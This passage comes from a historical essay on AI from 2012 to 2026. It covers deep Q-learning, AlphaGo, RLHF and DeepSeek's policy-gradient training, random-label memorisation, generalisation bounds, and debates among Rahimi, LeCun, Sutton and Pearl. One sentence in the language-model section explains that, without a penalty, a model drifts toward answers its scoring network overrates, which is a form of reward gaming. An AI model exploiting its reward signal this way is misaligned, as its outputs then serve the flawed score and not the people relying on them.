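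Narrow tasks did make methods easier to compare, as they had in speech research. Langley's description fits most of the work on support vector machines and boosting, but reinforcement learning is an exception. Its temporal-difference algorithm began in psychology and became a leading theory in neuroscience. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that certain dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys' brains behave like the algorithm's error δ. These neurons fire when a monkey receives unexpected juice. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, they fire in response to the light instead, and they stop firing if the juice doesn't arrive.

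### Subjects that shrank

Automated scientific discovery, on which Langley had worked with Herbert Simon, was one of several subjects that lost ground during these years. Their program BACON looked for combinations of measurements that stay constant. It rediscovered Kepler's third law by finding that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun, divided by the square of the time it takes to orbit, is the same for every planet. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 times as long to orbit it, and the cube of the first number and the square of the second are both about 141. People had to choose the right variables for BACON and supply fairly clean data.

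Explanation-based learning also declined. In this method, a program used a hand-written theory to prove why a single example worked, then turned the proof into a general rule. It needed almost no data, but it needed a nearly complete theory, which researchers seldom had. Research on analogy, story understanding and programs that modelled the whole human mind continued in smaller groups with their own meetings.

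Logic kept a larger role than these subjects, mainly in satisfiability solvers and in the formal vocabularies that organisations used to share data. Neural networks had a modest place from the start of the period, taking up one of the 27 chapters in Russell and Norvig's first edition.

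## What deep learning kept and what it set aside, 2012 to 2026

Neural networks moved to the centre of AI after 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. The network had eight layers and 60 million weights, and it learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs.

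Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, soon displaced support vector machines in vision and hidden Markov models in speech. It displaced much less in reinforcement learning, because researchers mostly put deep networks into algorithms they already had.

### Q-learning on Atari games

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the London company DeepMind trained a network to play seven video games. The network took the last four screens as input, because a single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Each screen was reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network produced a Q-value for each joystick action, and the reward was 1 when the score rose and −1 when it fell. It learned by Watkins's Q-learning, with the network replacing the table of Q-values.

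By then most reinforcement learning researchers used linear formulas because of the divergence results of the 1990s. Many thought TD-Gammon had worked only because backgammon has dice. Mnih and colleagues made the network more stable with experience replay, a technique from the early 1990s. The program stored its last million steps and trained on random samples of 32. Without replay, a program that currently rated moving left highest would train almost entirely on screens from the left-hand side.

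A second device appeared in the version that *Nature* published in 2015. Suppose the network rates both the current screen and the next one at 10, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, so the target is 10.9. The two screens look almost the same, so an update that raises the first rating by 0.5 also raises the second by about 0.5. The target is now 11.4, and the network is almost as far from it as before. The 2015 program therefore computed its targets with a frozen copy of the network, which it refreshed only once every 10,000 updates. The average scores in three games show what each device contributed:

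| Game | Replay and frozen target | Replay only | Frozen target only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |

The 2013 program beat earlier learning programs on six of its seven games and a human expert on three. The 2015 program reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. It explored only by sometimes acting at random, so it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player needs a long series of correct actions to earn any points.

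Neither replay nor frozen targets guarantee convergence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's convergence proof requires updating states in the order the process visits them, and replay shuffles that order. In their two-state example, a program that samples both states equally and fits its frozen targets fully still diverges, because w grows by 8% each time the program refreshes the targets.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie by three games to none in 2017. It searched a growing tree of positions, as UCT does, but with two networks to guide it. A policy network gave each move a a probability P(a), and a value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. At each position in the tree, the program chose the move with the highest

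Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the move's average result so far, n(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that position, and c is a constant. UCB1 tries every option once before it compares them, which takes about 250 simulations in a typical Go position. This formula lets the program ignore most moves from the start. If c is 1, a move with P = 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.01 after 100 simulations.

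The policy network can wrongly rate a good move as very unlikely. In the one game AlphaGo lost to Lee, it had put the probability of his decisive move at about one in 10,000.

AlphaGo's policy network was first trained to imitate human experts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games. It trained the policy network to predict the moves the search selected and the value network to predict who would win. The better networks then improved the search. This is a form of policy iteration in which the search improves the policy and the networks store the result. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi.

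### Bertsekas on AlphaZero

In *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, Bertsekas describes AlphaZero and TD-Gammon as programs of the same design. Both train a network in advance and look ahead from the current position during play. Bertsekas thinks the lookahead matters so much because it amounts to a step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation.

Newton's method solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solving the simpler equation that results. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation is the maximum of several linear expressions, one for each policy. The policy that looks best under the current guess provides the tangent, and solving the resulting linear equation gives that policy's true value. Operations researchers had connected policy iteration to Newton's method by the 1970s.

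For the worn machine of the first section, suppose training has produced the poor estimates V(Good) = 30 and V(Worn) = 15. When the machine is Worn, the owner compares 4 + 0.9 × 15 = 17.5 for running it with −5 + 0.9 × 30 = 22 for repairing it, and chooses repair. An owner who always repairs the machine when it is Worn earns the optimal values of 77.1 and 64.4, although the estimates were too low by almost 50. One sweep of value iteration would have raised the estimates only to 34.3 and 22.

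If the estimates are 30 and 25, looking one step ahead wrongly favours running the machine, but looking three steps ahead favours repair. Longer lookahead can therefore make up for worse training.

AlphaGo Zero's results fit this account. Its network alone was rated 3,055 on the Elo scale used for chess and Go players, while the full program with search was rated 5,185. With a gap that large, the weaker player should win about one game in 200,000. The account explains why search helps, but it can't be used to predict how well a given program will play, because AlphaZero's search skips most moves. Bertsekas accepts that no current method is guaranteed to work on most problems, and recommends trying several.

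### Language models and policy gradients

Developers first train a language model such as ChatGPT on an enormous collection of text to do the task that IBM's trigrams did, predicting the next word from the words before it. The model is a neural network and can take thousands of earlier words into account. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, where the state is the text so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy is the model.

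The first rewards came from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second network learns a score r for each answer such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, people should prefer A 88% of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions. This is a mild form of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. The developers then use a policy gradient method to raise the scores of the model's answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards answers that the scoring network overrates, much as the bicycle collected bonuses by riding in circles.

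OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and no such training.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results from training models with rewards that a program can calculate, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code passes its tests. The model writes 16 answers to each question. The update weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. This is Williams's REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline, plus limits on the size of each update. One DeepSeek model's success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition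 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The policy gradient formula applies here unchanged, because it requires only that the policy's probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, however many there are. The 1999 convergence theorem does not apply, because it assumed either the true values or a particular linear approximation, refitted after every change of policy. Dividing by the standard deviation also distorts the gradient by giving extra influence to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

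Exploration is also still a problem. If the model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no right answer 98% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group. The method therefore depends on earlier training on text to produce a model that sometimes succeeds.

ACM gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the "conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning". ACM (2025) called temporal-difference learning their foremost contribution and also credited their policy gradient methods, designs that combine learning with planning, and textbook. It cited AlphaGo and ChatGPT as results of the field. DeepSeek's method uses policy gradients but no temporal differences, because it scores only complete answers. Other methods for training language models still use a critic.

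### Networks that memorised random labels

The older theory of learning from examples was harder to reconcile with deep networks. Leslie Valiant won the 2010 Turing Award partly for founding that theory. In 2016, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, reported an experiment that the theory could not explain.

They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. They trained networks on the real labels, then replaced every label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. One network with 1.6 million weights gave these results:

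| Labels | Measures against overfitting | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | random cropping and a penalty on large weights | 100% | 89.1% |
| Real | neither | 100% | 85.8% |
| Random | neither | 100% | 9.8% |

Zhang and colleagues trained a network that memorised random labels for 50,000 photographs. Networks also fitted the labels when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

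A bound based on the VC dimension depends on what the network could represent and on the number of examples, not on the labels, so the same bound must cover both real and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 percentage points. Any valid bound of this kind must therefore allow a gap that large even for real labels, where the gap was 14 points. Bounds based on how much one training example can affect the result fail for the same reason if they ignore the labels. The network did almost as well without the standard measures against overfitting, so those measures did not explain its performance either.

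A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorise any labels for n examples with d inputs each. It uses d weights to place the examples at different points on a line. Suppose three examples lie at 1, 2 and 3, and three hidden units measure how far each example lies beyond 0, 1 and 2. Their outputs are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). To produce the labels 1, 0 and 1, the first output weight must be 1, the second −2 and the third 2. Each new example adds a unit whose output weight can be set to produce the new label, so there is always a solution. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the tested network.

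Researchers had met versions of this puzzle before. Boosting had kept improving on test data after its training error reached zero, and in 1995 LeCun's group could not explain why its digit network generalised so well. But the experiment ruled out a family of possible explanations.

### Simplicity without a theorem

Many researchers now think that training tends to find a simple network among all those that fit the data. For linear models, gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. Zhang and colleagues already had evidence that small weights alone don't explain why a model does well on new data. When they preprocessed the MNIST digits before fitting a kernel model, the size of the smallest solution rose from 220 to 390, but the test error halved.

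Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that such explanations rely on the older theory for their credibility. In that theory, "simple" describes the whole class of models a program can choose from, and a theorem links the simplicity of the class to accuracy on new data. In the newer explanations, the word describes the one model that training finds, and no comparable theorem shows that a simple model will generalise.

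Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University had argued in 2025 that deep learning is less mysterious than this, and that some older bounds still work. One of them applies to a model that can be written down in K bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its error on n training examples and on new ones is at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

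This bound can distinguish real from random labels. Fifty thousand random labels with ten possible values take about 166,000 bits to record, so a network that has memorised them generally can't be compressed much below that size. A network trained on real labels might compress further, but it would have to fit into about 5,800 bits, or one bit for every 286 weights, to guarantee a gap of at most 20 points with δ = 0.05.

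Researchers have obtained meaningful bounds of this type for some large networks, including language models, though usually only after compressing the networks heavily. These bounds partly answer Sterkenburg and his co-authors, because they connect a property of a single model to its accuracy. They don't explain why ordinary training should produce a compressible network.

### The alchemy dispute

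Some researchers objected that the field had stopped looking for explanations. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at the main neural-network conference for a 2007 paper on speeding up kernel methods. Synced (2017) reported that Rahimi recalled their worrying in 2007 about the conference's "rigor police", and said that "machine learning has become alchemy". Alchemists had made useful discoveries with a wrong theory. Rahimi thought working that way was good enough for photo-sharing services but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

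In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He likened using only methods that people understand to looking for lost car keys under a street light, and believed researchers had made this mistake when they abandoned neural networks in the 1990s. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from this analogy.

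Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than they seemed to. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that more mathematics for its own sake would not help, and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that he and Rahimi had not meant "alchemy" as an insult.

One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors said it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added noise that made these distributions unstable again, and the networks still trained well. The accepted explanation was probably wrong, as Rahimi had suspected, but the method had still been useful, which is consistent with LeCun's argument.

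### Human knowledge or experience

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) instead concluded from AI's history that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but general methods that can use more computing power later overtake those programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, and he named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

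Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people had designed the convolutional networks used in vision specifically for images, so human ingenuity had moved into network design rather than disappeared. He also objected to how much data and energy these methods need. Speech recognition and Go support Sutton's argument, but the fast planners and satisfiability solvers of the 1990s do not, because they owed most of their speed to better algorithms.

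Language models are a difficult case for the essay because they use enormous amounts of both computing power and human knowledge. David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that future agents would reach superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. Sutton told Patel in an interview, *Richard Sutton*, that language models only mimic people and have no goal, so nothing in their training defines a right thing to say.

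Patel objected that models trained to solve mathematical problems do have a goal. Sutton answered that in mathematics a program can work out the consequences of assumptions, whereas it has to learn how the physical world behaves. His criticism therefore applies better to the first stage of training, on text, than to the second, where models are rewarded for right answers. It also applies to models that stop learning once they are in use.

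In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". The founders want an agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts. Sutton admitted that month that nobody can build his proposed design yet (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). He also told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that the past eight years had disappointed him, because AlphaZero had already shown what a program could learn from simulated experience.

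Experimental evidence supports part of his complaint. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units, prevented the decline. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that the ideas behind this method can also cure forgetting. The experiment doesn't show that, because it didn't test how well the network remembered old tasks.

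Michael Littman, who helped bring POMDPs into AI, told Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, that deep networks had made the old problems of reinforcement learning "more solved in a practical sense" but no better understood. He thinks training on computer-checkable proofs is quite effective, but that household robots are far behind because real experience is slow to collect.

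LeCun also thinks language models are essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026). He wants programs that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of their actions, and that plan with those predictions. In 1990, Sutton's Dyna did this kind of planning on a small scale, using learned predictions stored in a table.

### Pearl on curve fitting

Judea Pearl received the 2011 Turing Award for developing "a calculus for probabilistic and causal reasoning". In 2018 he said that all of deep learning's impressive achievements amounted to "just curve fitting". He distinguishes three kinds of question: what an observation tells us about something else, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. He argues that observations without causal assumptions can answer only the first kind.

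Suppose half of a factory's 200 machines are old, and the mechanics mostly service those:

| Machines | Serviced | Breakdowns if serviced | Not serviced | Breakdowns if not serviced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| New | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

A network that sees only the service records will correctly predict more breakdowns among serviced machines. A manager who concluded that servicing causes breakdowns would be wrong, because it reduces them in both groups. If age is the only thing that affects both servicing and breakdowns, the manager can average the rates over all the machines:

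P(breakdown if we service every machine) = Σ P(breakdown | serviced, age) P(age)

This gives 22.5% with servicing and 35% without. To use the formula, we have to know that age is the variable to adjust for, and we could not learn that from more service records of the same kind.

Pearl's argument applies to learning from passive observation. A reinforcement learner that chooses which machines to service, partly at random, runs the experiment itself and can measure the effect directly. Language models are a less clear case, since Pearl acknowledged in 2023 that they can answer many causal questions despite learning from text alone. He explained that the text already contains causal knowledge that people had worked out.
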